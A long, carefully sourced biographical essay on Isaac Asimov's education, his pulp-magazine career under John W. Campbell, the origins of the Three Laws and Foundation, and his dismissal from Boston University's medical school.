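# Isaac Asimov's career: chemist, science-fiction writer and popularizer of science

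## From Russia to a Columbia doctorate: memoirs and university records

Isaac Asimov (about 1920 to 1992) was an American writer and biochemist who wrote or edited more than 500 books. Readers know him best for his science fiction, especially his robot stories and the Foundation series, about the fall of a galactic empire. He also explained science to the general public in books and magazine essays, and taught biochemistry at Boston University. He earned three degrees at Columbia University in New York between 1939 and 1948.

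### The autobiographies

Most information about Asimov's early life comes from Asimov himself. *In Memory Yet Green* (1979) and *In Joy Still Felt* (1980) total 640,000 words and follow his life in order up to 1978. A third book, *I. Asimov*, published in 1994 after his death, covers his whole life again, with more about his feelings and less about chronology. Encyclopedia Asimova's *1935* (2011), a post on a reader's blog that sorts his life by year, can only guess when he started college because the chapter on it gives no dates. Publishers Weekly's *I, Asimov*, a trade review of the 1994 book, criticizes its thin filler but describes some of the writing as among his liveliest.

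The two earlier volumes are the better source for dates, since Asimov wrote them using a diary he had kept from his teens. The diary doesn't cover his early childhood, so for those years he relied on memory and on what his parents told him. All three books are also Asimov's own account of himself, and he was a professional storyteller. After the first volume appeared, he told an interviewer, "I've done nothing in my life," and said it had taken shrewd writing to hide that.

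Readers can check some of this story against sources other than Asimov's memoirs. Columbia's archives hold papers from his first college, and the university publishes the year of his first degree. His dissertation and the joke he published while working on it exist in print. Government offices handled his emigration, citizenship and Army service, but the details usually told about them come largely from Asimov. He is also the source for the medical schools that refused him, his probation as a graduate student and the questions at his final examination.

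### Petrovichi to Brooklyn

Asimov was born in Petrovichi, in Soviet Russia, to Russian Jewish parents, Judah and Anna Rachel. His exact birth date is uncertain, but it fell between October 4, 1919, and January 2, 1920, and he celebrated his birthday on January 2. His mother later told a Brooklyn school that he was born on September 7, 1919, which got him into first grade a year early. He found out in third grade and insisted on an official correction to January 2. Because of that correction, he later had to spend most of a year in the Army.

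The family sailed from Liverpool on the *Baltic* and reached the United States on February 3, 1923. Asimov was three, so the two essays he wrote in the 1980s about the arrival must rely a good deal on what his family told him. One of them, written for *TV Guide*, describes him "sprouting measles" at Ellis Island. He became a citizen in 1928, at eight.

His parents bought a candy store in Brooklyn, then several others, and the whole family worked in them. The stores also sold newspapers and magazines, including the pulps, cheap fiction magazines that paid their writers by the word. Asimov had taught himself to read at five, and the stores gave him reading that the family could not otherwise have afforded. *Isaac Asimov Biography*, on the study-guide site Owl Eyes, dates his first science-fiction magazine, an issue of *Amazing Stories*, to the summer of 1929. His father, Judah, thought only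 bums read pulps and at first forbade them, but relented when *Science Wonder Stories* appeared because its title began with "Science". Asimov was writing stories by the age of eleven.

### Seth Low Junior College

Asimov graduated from Boys High School in Brooklyn at fifteen and applied to Columbia College, the university's undergraduate college for men, which rejected him. Tablet's *Columbia and Its Forgotten Jewish Campus*, the page for a podcast episode about the case, recounts that admissions officials directed him to Seth Low Junior College, a separate Columbia campus in Brooklyn, 11 miles from the main one. He first tried the City College of New York. According to Encyclopedia Asimova, he stayed three days, during which he took an IQ test and had a physical examination that classified him as "PD", or poorly developed. He then accepted a scholarship at Seth Low.

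Asimov had never heard of Seth Low Junior College, and he later wrote that he never met anyone who had, apart from its former students. Its surviving papers fill two boxes. The guide to them, Columbia University Rare Book and Manuscript Library's *Seth Low Junior College records* (2025), describes in some detail how the college worked. It opened in 1928 with the same entrance requirements, faculty and tuition as Columbia College. It used rooms in the Brooklyn Law School and had its own library and its own laboratories for zoology and psychology. Students had to travel to the main campus in Morningside Heights, Manhattan, for chemistry and physics.

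Students did not get a degree for the two-year course. Afterward, a student could go on to one of the university's professional schools or spend three years at Morningside Heights as a "University Undergraduate", which did not make him a member of Columbia College.

The university's stated reason for this was a growing demand in Brooklyn for courses that prepared students for professional schools. That is partly credible, since Columbia had been teaching premedical courses there since 1916 and pre-law courses since 1925. But the students were predominantly Jewish and Italian, and they had met the same entrance requirements as the young men at Morningside Heights. Demand for courses alone does not easily explain why so many of them had applied to Columbia College first.

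Robert McCaughey, a historian of Columbia, has no doubt that the university created Seth Low for Jewish students. In Columbia Daily Spectator's *Nearly a Century Ago, Columbia’s Jewish Applicants Were Sent to Brooklyn* (2019), he says that in the early twentieth century the College admitted about half of all applicants but only one in six Jewish applicants. He also found that the Jewish share of the College's enrollment fell from 40 to 25 percent after Seth Low opened. The junior college may not explain the whole drop, since interviewers were also advising Jewish applicants to consider New York University and City College. Nicholas Murray Butler, Columbia's president at the time, gave a different reason, saying he wanted fewer students from New York's public schools and more from the rest of the country. McCaughey replies that a disproportionate number of the city's high-school graduates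 were Jewish. Admitting fewer public-school students would therefore have reduced Jewish enrollment too, whatever Butler intended.

Columbia University Libraries' *Jews at Columbia* (2024) quotes a 1913 letter in which a trustee, William Parsons, argued against ever seating a Jew on the board and called Jews "the worst type of our emigrants". Butler judged the letter "true as gospel". A 1910 memo for the Committee on Instruction had a special section on what to do about Jewish applicants. Both documents predate Seth Low Junior College by at least fifteen years, so they are evidence of what the men in charge thought but do not record the decision to create it. The Columbia University Libraries post nonetheless concludes that the university meant Seth Low to "weed out" Jewish students, along with Italians and others it did not want uptown. Given the letters, the admission rates and the make-up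 of the student body, that is by far the most likely reading.

The students seem to have reached that conclusion at the time. In *The Seth Low Scop* (2025), Relly Robinson, who helped digitize their newspaper, describes how they named it the *Scop* in parody of the *Spec*, the daily paper at Morningside Heights, and made fun of their own exile. The Columbia Daily Spectator reports that Will Katz offered to give up his Seth Low credits and start again as a freshman if Columbia College would admit him. When it still refused, he wrote of "the insult that Seth Low throws to the Jewish race". Decades later, Asimov wrote that the school existed to give a Columbia education to "bright youngsters of unacceptable social characteristics" without formally admitting them to the College.

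It is harder to say whether Columbia College refused Asimov in particular for that reason. The inventory of the Seth Low papers lists no file on the College's admission decisions, and at fifteen he was young for any college.

### From zoology to chemistry

Asimov had only one year at Seth Low. Brooklyn College, which charged no tuition, had opened in 1930 and drawn students away, and in 1936 Columbia announced that it would close the junior college for lack of money. It admitted nobody new and moved the remaining students to Morningside Heights. (Some accounts date the end to 1938, when the last activities under the college's name stopped.)

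By then he had switched from zoology to chemistry. He had intended to become a doctor, but gave up zoology after his first semester because he disapproved of dissecting an alley cat.

Asimov finished his first degree in 1939. The best independent confirmation is Columbia University School of General Studies' *Notable Alumni*, which lists him under that year. The list puts an asterisk against people who attended without graduating, such as J. D. Salinger, also under 1939, and Asimov has none. The School of General Studies is the later name of the division that took in the Seth Low students. Asimov's degree was a Bachelor of Science, which reflected his admission through that division rather than his subject. The Columbia University Rare Book and Manuscript Library guide shows that University Undergraduates received a BS rather than a Bachelor of Arts, even if they had studied the liberal arts.

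Columbia College made some amends in 1983. Its dean, Robert Pollack, had come across the history of Seth Low and invited Asimov to his office to receive an honorary diploma. Because the College required its graduates to pass a swimming test, Pollack had him take off a shoe and put his foot in a bucket of water.

Asimov still planned to study medicine, but he went through two rounds of applications and every medical school rejected him. The Seth Low boxes contain test scores, class rankings and recommendations for students applying to medical schools in those years, but the inventory sorts them by year, not by student, so it doesn't show whether his are among them. He then applied to Columbia's graduate program in chemistry, which rejected him at first but later admitted him on probation. He paid part of his way by selling stories to magazines, and received his Master of Arts in 1941.

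### The Navy Yard and the Army

The war interrupted Asimov's doctorate. From 1942 to 1945 he worked as a civilian chemist at the Naval Air Experimental Station, part of the Philadelphia Navy Yard. Two of his colleagues there, Robert A. Heinlein and L. Sprague de Camp, were also science-fiction writers.

The Army drafted him in September 1945, after the fighting had ended. If his papers had still carried his mother's date of September 7, 1919, instead of the corrected birth date, he would officially have been twenty-six and too old for the draft. In 1946 the Army assigned him to the task force for Operation Crossroads, the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Then a clerical error stopped his military allotment, and the Army took him off the task force days before it sailed. He made corporal on July 11, received an honorable discharge on July 26, and went back to Columbia.

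### Tyrosinase and thiotimoline

He completed his dissertation in 1948 under the chemist Charles Dawson. Its title begins *The kinetics of the reaction inactivation of tyrosinase* and goes on to name the reaction, the "aerobic oxidation of catechol". Tyrosinase is an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and enzymes of this kind turn a cut apple or potato brown. Catechol is a small molecule, a ring of six carbon atoms with an oxygen-and-hydrogen group on each of two neighboring carbons. With tyrosinase present, catechol reacts quickly with oxygen from the air (the "aerobic oxidation") and loses hydrogen, which ends up in water.

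In principle, an enzyme comes out of a reaction unchanged and can act on one molecule after another indefinitely. Tyrosinase, however, loses its activity during the reaction it speeds up. This loss is the "reaction inactivation" in the title, and "kinetics" is the study of how fast such processes occur.

The speed at which the enzyme loses activity limits how much catechol it can oxidize. Suppose there is plenty of catechol and oxygen, the reaction starts at a rate *v*, and the enzyme loses activity at a steady proportional rate *k*. The total amount of catechol oxidized then levels off at *v* divided by *k*, however much is left in the flask. An enzyme that starts by oxidizing 10 units a minute, and whose activity decays at a rate of 10 percent a minute, will never oxidize more than 100 units. A chemist who follows the reaction as it slows can therefore work out how quickly the enzyme is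 failing. Asimov and Dawson published a paper from this work, *On the Reaction Inactivation of Tyrosinase during the Aerobic Oxidation of Catechol*, in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1950. The paper documents his laboratory research independently of his memoirs.

The same experiments led to a mock research paper that was far more widely read. They involved dissolving catechol in water, and in 1947 Asimov noticed that the crystals vanished the moment they touched the surface. He thought that if they were any more soluble, they would dissolve before they reached it. He had a dissertation to write and worried that nine years of writing readable fiction had spoiled him for academic prose, so he practiced by writing up the idea as a research paper. *The Endochronic Properties of Resublimated Thiotimoline* has graphs, tables and references to nonexistent journals, and describes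 a compound that dissolves up to 1.12 seconds before anyone adds the water.

Asimov wrote the spoof chemistry paper "The Endochronic Properties of Resublimated Thiotimoline" on June 8, 1947, and John W. Campbell, editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, accepted it two days later. Asimov asked for a pseudonym because he would soon face a panel of Columbia chemists who might not be amused. Campbell agreed, but the piece appeared in the March 1948 issue under Asimov's own name, and copies circulated in the chemistry department.

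Asimov recalled that at the end of his oral examination, one of the examiners asked him a last question, about thiotimoline. He took this to mean that he had passed, and laughed so helplessly that someone had to lead him out of the room. The magazine itself confirms the article's existence, date and byline, but the exchange in the examination room rests on Asimov's account in *The Early Asimov* (1972), a collection of his stories with autobiographical notes, published twenty-four years after the event. It may well have happened much as he told it, though as a practiced short-story writer he may also have embellished it.

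After finishing his doctorate, he did a year of postdoctoral research under another chemist, Robert Elderfield. In 1949 he left New York for a teaching post in Boston.

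## Writing for John W. Campbell: the magazine record, 1938 to 1949

While Asimov trained as a chemist, he was also learning to write for the pulps. For his first eleven years as a writer, he sold nothing but science-fiction stories to magazines. The editor who did most to shape them was John W. Campbell, who ran *Astounding Science-Fiction* from late 1937 until he died in 1971. (He renamed it *Analog* in 1960.)

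This part of Asimov's life is better documented than his childhood because the magazines carry dates and bylines, and libraries kept them. The Online Books Page's *Astounding Stories*, a university library's index, lists the magazine's issues by volume and number and notes copyright renewals. A dated issue proves that a story appeared and shows its wording and byline. It provides little evidence of when the author wrote the story or who had the idea, and most of the evidence on those questions comes from Asimov himself. Cover dates are also later than the dates when issues went on sale. The March 1939 issue of *Amazing Stories*, which contained his first professional story, went on sale on January 10.

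### The first meeting

Asimov began "Cosmic Corkscrew", the first story he intended to sell, in May 1937 and gave up after a few pages. The story treats time as a coil, like a bedspring. Its hero crosses from one turn of the coil to the next and finds an Earth where all animal life has just vanished. After returning home, he tells his story from an asylum.

In May 1938 the June *Astounding* did not arrive on its usual day, so Asimov took the subway to the publisher, Street & Smith, to find out why. The magazine had changed its schedule. The episode got him writing again, and he finished the story on June 19. Neither he nor his father knew how writers submitted manuscripts, so on June 21 he shaved, went back to Street & Smith and asked to see the editor.

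Asimov recalls in *The Early Asimov* that he expected to be thrown out, but Campbell talked with him for more than an hour, showed him the coming issues, and promised to read the story that night and explain what was wrong with it if he turned it down. Campbell's two-page rejection came on June 23. He disliked the slow opening, the stiff dialogue, the first-person narration and the suicide at the end. He also pointed out that 9,000 words was too long for a short story and too short for a novelette. Asimov was so pleased with the letter that he drafted half of another story that day.

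Asimov took these dates from his diary, which begins on January 1, 1938. In a 1968 essay written from memory, he had said that he telephoned Street & Smith about the missing issue, and he was astonished to find from the diary that he had gone there in person. Encyclopedia Asimova's *21 June 1938* (2011) quotes another version of the first meeting, in which Asimov describes Campbell as "not quite twenty-eight", though Campbell had turned twenty-eight thirteen days earlier. These errors are small, but Asimov quotes the diary only on the rejection letters, so his account of the conversation itself may rest on memory. He also says Campbell showed him that two of his letters to the magazine were about to appear in the July and August issues, which can be checked.

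### Selling to other editors

Asimov took his second story, "Stowaway", to Campbell on July 18, and Campbell returned it with a letter four days later. Campbell found no particular fault in the story, only a general amateurishness, and predicted that Asimov would start to sell after perhaps a year's work and a dozen stories. Asimov called the letter "the next best thing to an acceptance" in his diary.

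He made an earlier sale, though not to Campbell. He finished "Marooned Off Vesta" on July 30 but held it back for a month, afraid of wearing out his welcome. Campbell rejected it on September 8. The next day Asimov mailed it to *Amazing Stories*, whose editor, Raymond A. Palmer, accepted it on October 21. By then Asimov had written six stories and received nine rejections. A check for $64, one cent a word, followed on October 31. *Amazing* ran the story in its March 1939 issue and another, "The Weapon Too Dreadful to Use", in May.

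*Astounding* came third, publishing "Trends" in July 1939, almost exactly a year after Campbell's forecast. The online SF Encyclopedia's entry *Campbell, John W, Jr* counts Asimov among the writers Campbell had discovered by 1939. That is fair given Campbell's coaching, but Palmer, whom Asimov had still never met in 1972, was the first to buy his work.

The July 1939 issue later became famous. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Astounding Science-Fiction* dates the start of Campbell's "Golden Age" to that summer. A. E. van Vogt's first science-fiction story appeared alongside "Trends", and Robert A. Heinlein's first followed in August. Readers recognized both men as stars almost at once, while Asimov, by his own account, "came up only gradually". By the end of July 1940 he had written 22 stories in 25 months, and by his count 13 of them reached print. He published seven stories in four magazines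 in 1940, only one of them in *Astounding*.

The count of 13 is probably one too low. In 1972 Asimov listed "The Weapon", from the autumn of 1938, among his lost and unsold stories. He remembered that *Astonishing Stories* had shown interest in it nearly three years later, but thought the sale had fallen through. SF Encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac* lists "The Weapon" in the May 1942 issue of *Super Science Stories*, the sister magazine of *Astonishing*, under the name H. B. Ogden. The title and timing fit, so he had most likely sold the story and forgotten, even though he had a diary to consult.

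Frederik Pohl, a friend from science-fiction fan clubs, edited both of those magazines on a very small budget when he was barely twenty. In November 1939 he accepted "Stowaway", which three other magazines had turned down, and retitled it "The Callistan Menace". Asimov earned $32.50 for it, at half a cent a word. *Future Fiction* paid the same rate for "Ring Around the Sun", another story Campbell had rejected, but took more than a year to send the $25. Asimov thought Pohl had perhaps done more than anyone except Campbell to start his career. Science-fiction magazines boomed in the late 1930s, and the new ones gave Asimov far more places to sell stories that Campbell rejected.

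### How Campbell worked with him

At first Asimov allowed himself one visit a month to Campbell's office, but the visits became almost weekly while he lived in New York. Campbell usually answered a submission within days, while *Thrilling Wonder Stories* kept one story for four weeks and sent a form letter for another. Years later Asimov asked Campbell why he had bothered with him after "Cosmic Corkscrew". Campbell agreed that the story had been impossible, but said Asimov was eager, listened, and clearly wouldn't quit however many rejections he got.

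Campbell also gave writers premises for entire stories. Uncanny Magazine's *The Most Powerful Force*, an essay by his biographer Alec Nevala-Lee, describes him as treating science fiction like a laboratory with himself as head of research. His ideal author was a scientist or engineer who wrote on the side, because such a person knew the technical background and was more willing than a professional to revise to order. Asimov, a chemistry student who took criticism gladly, was close to this ideal. In February 1941 Campbell invited "spare-time writers" to contribute, telling them that a short story would buy a couple of new suits and a novel a new car or so. Street & Smith was rich enough for him to pay the best rates in the field, and to pay on acceptance rather than publication.

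How much this method contributed to the magazine's success is debatable. Nevala-Lee thinks Campbell benefited more from talented people turning up at the right moment than from any system, and SF Encyclopedia's history of the magazine also treats their arrival as a coincidence. Some later writers could not work with him at all. Larry Niven complained, "He liked his ideas better than mine." But Campbell deserves more credit for Asimov than for Heinlein, who was already a mature man with plans of his own when he came to the magazine. Asimov was eighteen and brought a story that nobody was likely to buy, and the rejection letters show him improving almost month by month.

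### "Nightfall"

"Nightfall" began with one of Campbell's premises. Ralph Waldo Emerson had written that if the stars appeared on one night in a thousand years, people would "believe and adore". Campbell discussed the line with Asimov, suggested that people might react quite differently, and asked him to write the story.

Asimov wrote it, his thirty-second story, between March 17 and April 9, 1941, and sold it on April 24. Literary Hub's *One Great Short Story to Read Today* places the conversation a few weeks into spring, which is too late if he was already writing on March 17. He was not yet a big name. Telltale Books' *Isaac Asimov*, a dated list of his fiction, includes only fourteen stories through the April 1941 issues.

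The story takes place on a planet with six suns, at least one of which is always in the sky. An eclipse brings a single night about every two thousand years. Scientists have worked out that civilization collapses on the same cycle, and they suspect that the cause is the effect of total darkness on people who have never known it. They are partly right, but the sight of thousands upon thousands of stars is what finally drives people mad.

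*Astounding* printed "Nightfall" in September 1941. UNB Libraries' *Astounding Science Fiction, volume 28, number 1*, a catalog record of the issue, describes Hubert Rogers's cover, which shows an observatory with its roof partly open, fire on the horizon, and a kneeling figure who screams and holds something burning. The cover is good evidence of what Campbell thought of the story at the time. Asimov (1941) used Emerson's sentence as the epigraph to *Nightfall*, which fits the account of the conversation, but the only evidence of who brought the quotation to whom is recollection.

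The story's reputation kept growing. In 1968 the Science Fiction Writers of America voted it the best science-fiction short story from before 1965, when their Nebula Awards began. SF Encyclopedia calls it probably the most famous American science-fiction story. But a reviewer in the online magazine Strange Horizons calls it "over-beloved" and much prefers Asimov's robot story "Reason", from April 1941.

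"Nightfall" probably sped up a rise that had already begun, although Asimov called the story a watershed, after which the science-fiction world knew he existed. *Astonishing* had based its December 1940 cover on one of his earlier stories and put his name in bold, and the editor Donald Wollheim told him in 1941 that he had bought "The Secret Sense" only for the name. But Asimov also said that nobody at the time, except perhaps Campbell, rated him above a "third rater" who published often, and the reputation of "Nightfall" as a classic probably came later.

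### Robots and the Three Laws

Asimov's first robot story also appeared outside *Astounding*, in Pohl's *Super Science Stories* for September 1940. It was titled "Strange Playfellow", and Asimov later renamed it "Robbie". In the introduction to the 1982 collection *The Complete Robot*, he explained that he was reacting against the usual plot, in which robots turn on their makers like Frankenstein's monster. His own robots have "positronic" brains, a fictional technology, with safety rules built in.

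The finished rules are called the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law. It must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

SF Encyclopedia says "Liar!" introduced all three Laws of Robotics, but the story as it appears in *Astounding* for May 1941 has only one. An unexplained fault in assembly has produced a robot, Herbie, who can read minds. Herbie falsely tells the psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague loves her, and the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director has resigned and named him as successor. Calvin works out that Herbie lied because every robot obeys a "fundamental law" against injuring people, even under orders, and he could see in their minds that the truth would hurt. She takes her revenge by trapping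 him in a contradiction. Bogert and the director want to know what went wrong in assembly, but it would wound them to hear the answer from a machine. Herbie will hurt them whether he answers or stays silent, and the dilemma destroys his mind.

The single law in "Liar!" already has some of the structure of the later Three Laws. It holds even against a direct order, so it ranks safety above obedience. Calvin's trap works only if silence can count as an injury, which anticipates the later clause about harm through inaction. But the characters don't state a separate law of obedience or mention self-preservation.

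The same issue contains the earliest use of the word "robotics" recorded in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The director, Alfred Lanning, calls mind-reading the most important advance in robotics in decades. Asimov coined the word unknowingly, assuming that it already existed by analogy with "mechanics" and "hydraulics".

All three laws appear ten months later in *Runaround* (1942), when the engineer Gregory Powell counts them off on his fingers as the "three fundamental Rules of Robotics". (The text that circulates online is not a scan of the March 1942 issue, so its wording may differ slightly.) Powell and his partner, Mike Donovan, are on Mercury and will die of heat unless they get selenium to repair their station. They have sent a robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away, but he is circling it and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

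Powell explains that each rule sets up a kind of voltage in the robot's brain, and the robot follows the strongest. Normally an order easily outweighs a robot's caution. But Speedy was expensive, so his makers strengthened his instinct for self-preservation, and Donovan gave the order casually, which weakened its pull. The pool is dangerous, so when Speedy gets too close, the Third Law drives him back, and when he is far enough away, the Second Law sends him forward again. He circles at the distance where the two balance. Powell breaks the deadlock by putting his own life in danger, which works because the First Law outweighs both.

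The rules kept murderous robots out of Asimov's stories, but they also gave him a supply of puzzles, as both plots show. He could look for a case where the rules conflicted or where someone had read them too narrowly. SF Encyclopedia compares this to lawyers looking for loopholes, and suspects that Asimov had little scientific purpose in mind.

The magazines don't show who thought of the Laws of Robotics. Asimov and Campbell each essentially credited the other with formulating them, so there is no obvious reason to disbelieve either. Perhaps Campbell put into words what he found in Asimov's early robot stories. "Liar!" fits that reading because one law is explicit in it and part of a second is implied, though Campbell had edited that story too. A volume of Campbell's letters with Asimov and van Vogt came out in 1993, but Asimov and Campbell saw each other so often in 1941 that they may never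 have discussed the Laws in writing.

### Foundation and a galaxy without aliens

Campbell also wanted his writers to set their stories in a consistent future. His editorial for May 1941, in the same issue as "Liar!", praised Heinlein for placing story after story on one timeline, and the magazine printed part of Heinlein's chart. Campbell argued that writers who made up a new future each time never achieved a world that felt "lived-in".

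A year later, in May 1942, *Astounding* published "Foundation". The editorial shows what Campbell was asking for in print, though it doesn't prove that he steered Asimov toward a series. According to SF Encyclopedia, Asimov first planned a series of stories set in space that would retell moments from the fall of the Roman Empire, and the project became much weightier as he discussed it with Campbell.

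In the stories, the mathematician Hari Seldon has invented psychohistory, a science that uses statistics to predict the behavior of very large populations. Seldon foresees that the Galactic Empire will fall and that 30,000 years of disorder will follow. He can't prevent the fall, but he plans to shorten the disorder to 1,000 years and begins by setting up two Foundations. Asimov later tested the premise with the Mule, a mind-controlling mutant whom Seldon's statistics could not have predicted. The series ran in *Astounding* until January 1950, and Asimov then collected it in three books.

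The galaxy in Asimov's future history contains only humans because of a disagreement with Campbell, who would not accept stories in which aliens were superior to people. SF Encyclopedia reports that Asimov responded by leaving aliens out altogether, though this account of his motive rests on testimony. It was a shrewd compromise, since he kept his best market without having to write about humans beating inferior species. SF Encyclopedia judges that Campbell's editorials in the 1950s were sometimes close to racist. If he already held such views in the early 1940s, it is easy to see why Asimov preferred to avoid the subject.

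Campbell also continued to reject stories by Asimov. In 1941 he started "Probability Zero", a department for very short stories, and asked experienced writers, including Asimov, to help launch it. Asimov was surprised when Campbell then turned down his story "Big Game". Another very short piece, "Time Pussy", appeared in April 1942 under the name George E. Dale.

### What the writing paid

In his first four years Asimov sold 28 stories for a total of $1,788.50, or just under $64 a story, almost exactly what Palmer had paid for the first one. He averaged about $450 a year from these sales, compared with a salary of $2,600 at the Navy Yard.

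He took the comparison seriously. After finishing "Victory Unintentional" in February 1942, he wrote no fiction for a year. He drifted away from fan clubs, stopped reading the new magazines and expected to make his career in chemistry. Having Heinlein and de Camp as colleagues, and seeing the stories he had already sold continue to appear, may have kept him from giving up writing for good.

Asimov earned more when he started writing again. Campbell raised his rate per word, anthologies reprinted his stories, and Orson Welles bought the rights to "Evidence", a story about robots. By the end of the war he was earning half as much from writing as from the Navy Yard, even after a raise there, but he still didn't believe that writing could support a family. Looking back in 1972, he thought he had earned about the right amount for his education, enough to pay for his studies but not enough to tempt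 him to abandon them. His regular visits to Campbell's office ended in 1949, when he moved to Boston.

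## Boston University and the turn to science writing: employment and publishing records

Asimov owed his only academic job partly to his fiction. William Boyd, a biochemist at the Boston University School of Medicine, had written to compliment him on "Nightfall", and the two men corresponded for years. When the school made Boyd professor of immunochemistry, he asked Asimov to take over his old position. The school offered an associate professorship, withdrew it, and then offered the lower rank of instructor in biochemistry at $5,000 a year. Asimov had no other offers and accepted, though he dreaded leaving New York.

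Asimov started at Boston University in 1949. *Isaac Asimov Born*, a page on the Massachusetts history site Mass Moments, places him there in 1948, a year too early. Boston University's *Isaac Asimov Becomes a University Instructor*, a short online entry, gives the date as February 28, 1949. But he didn't move to Boston until May, or to the Somerville home mentioned in the entry until July. The February date may be when the school appointed him.

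*Asimov, Isaac 1920–1992*, a reference entry on Encyclopedia.com, lists his later ranks as instructor until 1951, assistant professor until 1955, associate professor until 1979 and full professor until he died. These titles are correct, but they don't show that his salary stopped in 1958.

### Teaching, research and a textbook

Boston University's entry describes Asimov as doing cancer research at the medical school and writing pulp science fiction in his spare time. His teaching is easier to document. Boston University School of Medicine's *Facts* (1958), a guide that students wrote for the incoming class, describes the biochemistry course, in which Asimov and three colleagues shared five lectures a week. The lectures covered proteins, carbohydrates, fats and nucleic acids, then metabolism, and finally topics such as nutrition, genetics and radiation. Students also spent two afternoons a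 week in the laboratory, where they tested blood and urine and worked with radioactive isotopes.

At first the school didn't mind his other career. When he saw that the jacket for his first novel, *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), mentioned his faculty position, he was surprised and asked the dean whether he should resign. As Asimov told the story, the dean asked, "Is it a good book?" Asimov replied that the publishers thought so, and the dean said the school would then be glad to be identified with it. Asimov probably polished the dialogue in retelling it, but the school did promote him twice in the next five years.

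With Boyd and another colleague, Burnham Walker, Asimov also wrote a textbook for medical students, *Biochemistry and Human Metabolism*. Williams & Wilkins published the first edition in Baltimore in 1952, according to Texas A&M's library catalog (Walker, 1952). Seiler's *A List of Isaac Asimov's Books*, which follows Asimov's own numbering, lists it as number 8, also under 1952. Open Library gives the same year and dates the later editions to 1954 and 1957. James Gunn, who knew Asimov and wrote a book about him, misdates the textbook to 1953 in a centenary article, *Asimov at 100* (2020).

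Asimov did not enjoy writing the textbook. Asimov Reviews' *Biochemistry and Human Metabolism*, from a site that reviews his books one by one, rates it more highly than he did, apart from the outdated science and a "turgid" style that the reviewer blames on the genre. His first nonfiction book without a co-author, *The Chemicals of Life* (1954), covers enzymes, vitamins and hormones. Asimov Reviews' *The Chemicals of Life* describes it as basically the textbook rewritten for young readers.

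### How he lost his salary and kept his title

By 1952 Asimov was earning more from writing than from the university. He eventually stopped doing research and only lectured. In 1955 the school promoted him to associate professor with tenure, which normally protects an academic from dismissal. In December 1957 it nevertheless dismissed him from his teaching post, effective June 30, 1958.

The university's reason was that he did no research. Gunn writes that when the school reprimanded him for this, Asimov answered that he considered his writing his research. There was also a complaint about working hours, and Asimov Reviews' *In Joy Still Felt* traces the fight to nonfiction books he had been writing on school time. EBSCO's summary of the same memoir instead says that his growing success in science fiction intruded on his duties. The nonfiction seems the more likely source of trouble, since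 he could regard it as part of his job as a biochemist and so had less reason to keep it out of the office.

The students' guide supports the university on the facts. It gives a research interest for each of the other three biochemistry lecturers. F. Marott Sinex, the department's chairman, studied the role of connective-tissue proteins in aging, Boyd worked on blood groups, and Fabian Lionetti used radioactive tracers. The students mentioned no research by Asimov. They described him, evidently with approval, as a professional science writer with many books "for students and laymen" and a number of science-fiction novels.

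His answer to the university was only partly convincing. When a medical school asks its faculty for research, it usually means new findings, and his books explained other people's findings. But he had tenure and was still lecturing, and none of these accounts mentions a complaint about his lectures.

He contested the decision for two years. He and the university then agreed that he would keep his title and give the opening lecture of a biochemistry course each year, but he did not get his salary back. According to a Stanford Law School page on him, from 1958 he no longer received "any even semi-serious academic pay". The title may have been worth the trouble, because a professorship in biochemistry was clearly useful to a science writer. On October 18, 1979, the university promoted him to full professor in recognition of his writing.

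The medical school's annual bulletins confirm Asimov's and Chester Keefer's titles but not their quarrel. The 1957–58 bulletin, from the year of the dismissal, lists Asimov as associate professor of biochemistry and Keefer as director and dean (Boston University, 1957). The 1963–64 bulletin lists Asimov at the same rank and at the school's address, just as it would a colleague on full salary (Boston University, 1963). By then Keefer was an emeritus professor, and the school had an acting dean.

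These listings help explain why accounts of his departure vary. Some say he left by choice. Gunn correctly describes the reprimand, the termination and the two-year battle, but then writes that Asimov, once allowed to stay, "chose instead to leave" and write. That can't be the whole story if he was on the faculty list in 1963 and received a promotion in 1979. Mass Moments says he became a full-time writer in 1958 and kept his affiliation, which is true but omits the dismissal. Asimov called his own chapter on it "Fired!", according to the contents page of *I. Asimov* reproduced on the Czech book site obalkyknih.cz.

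Other accounts overstate how long he taught. The review Time's *OPUS 200 by Isaac Asimov* credits him with two decades of teaching biochemistry in Boston, but his regular paid teaching lasted nine years, although he lived in the area for about two decades. Boston University's *Why Isaac Asimov's Novels Still Speak to Us Today* (2020) calls him the university's most prolific faculty member and a professor of biochemistry, but doesn't mention how long he was on the payroll.

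Nearly everything known about the argument itself comes from Asimov, whom the university dismissed. He told the story in two memoirs, and Gunn had interviewed him. The university's published lists give no reasons, and its online pages about him omit the episode. His personal papers at Boston University fill 464 boxes, but they begin in 1965, several years after the settlement, so they may not add much. The dates and the outcome are fairly secure, but the university's side of the conversations is known mainly through Asimov's accounts.

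### Before and after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch made many Americans worry about the state of their own science, and accounts of Asimov's career often treat it as the start of his science writing. According to Mass Moments, he wanted to improve the public's understanding of science and turned from fiction to nonfiction in 1959.

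His numbered list shows that he had started earlier. By the end of 1956 he had published five nonfiction books: the medical textbook, *The Chemicals of Life*, *Races and People*, *Chemistry and Human Health* and *Inside the Atom*. Two more appeared in 1957. Seiler warns that some books came out long after Asimov finished them, so publication years are only a rough guide to when he wrote them. Such a delay would put the start of his science writing even longer before the launch.

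The list also has five books for 1957, three of them fiction, and eight for 1960, all nonfiction. Before Sputnik, his science books for general readers had all come from one small publisher, Abelard-Schuman. By 1960 Houghton Mifflin, Random House and Basic Books were publishing them too. Gunn also connects Sputnik with new opportunities for popular science, and the increase in publishers is good evidence that the demand was real.

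Asimov began to publish far less fiction. He published two novels in 1958, one of them a mystery, and then no new novel until *Fantastic Voyage* (1966), which he adapted from a film script.

Asimov's notice of dismissal came only two months after Sputnik's launch, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. Losing his teaching duties gave him more time to write, but he could have spent that time on science fiction, which had made his name. The dismissal therefore probably explains how much he wrote better than it explains why he wrote about science. The new publishers and his own sense of purpose are more likely reasons for that choice.

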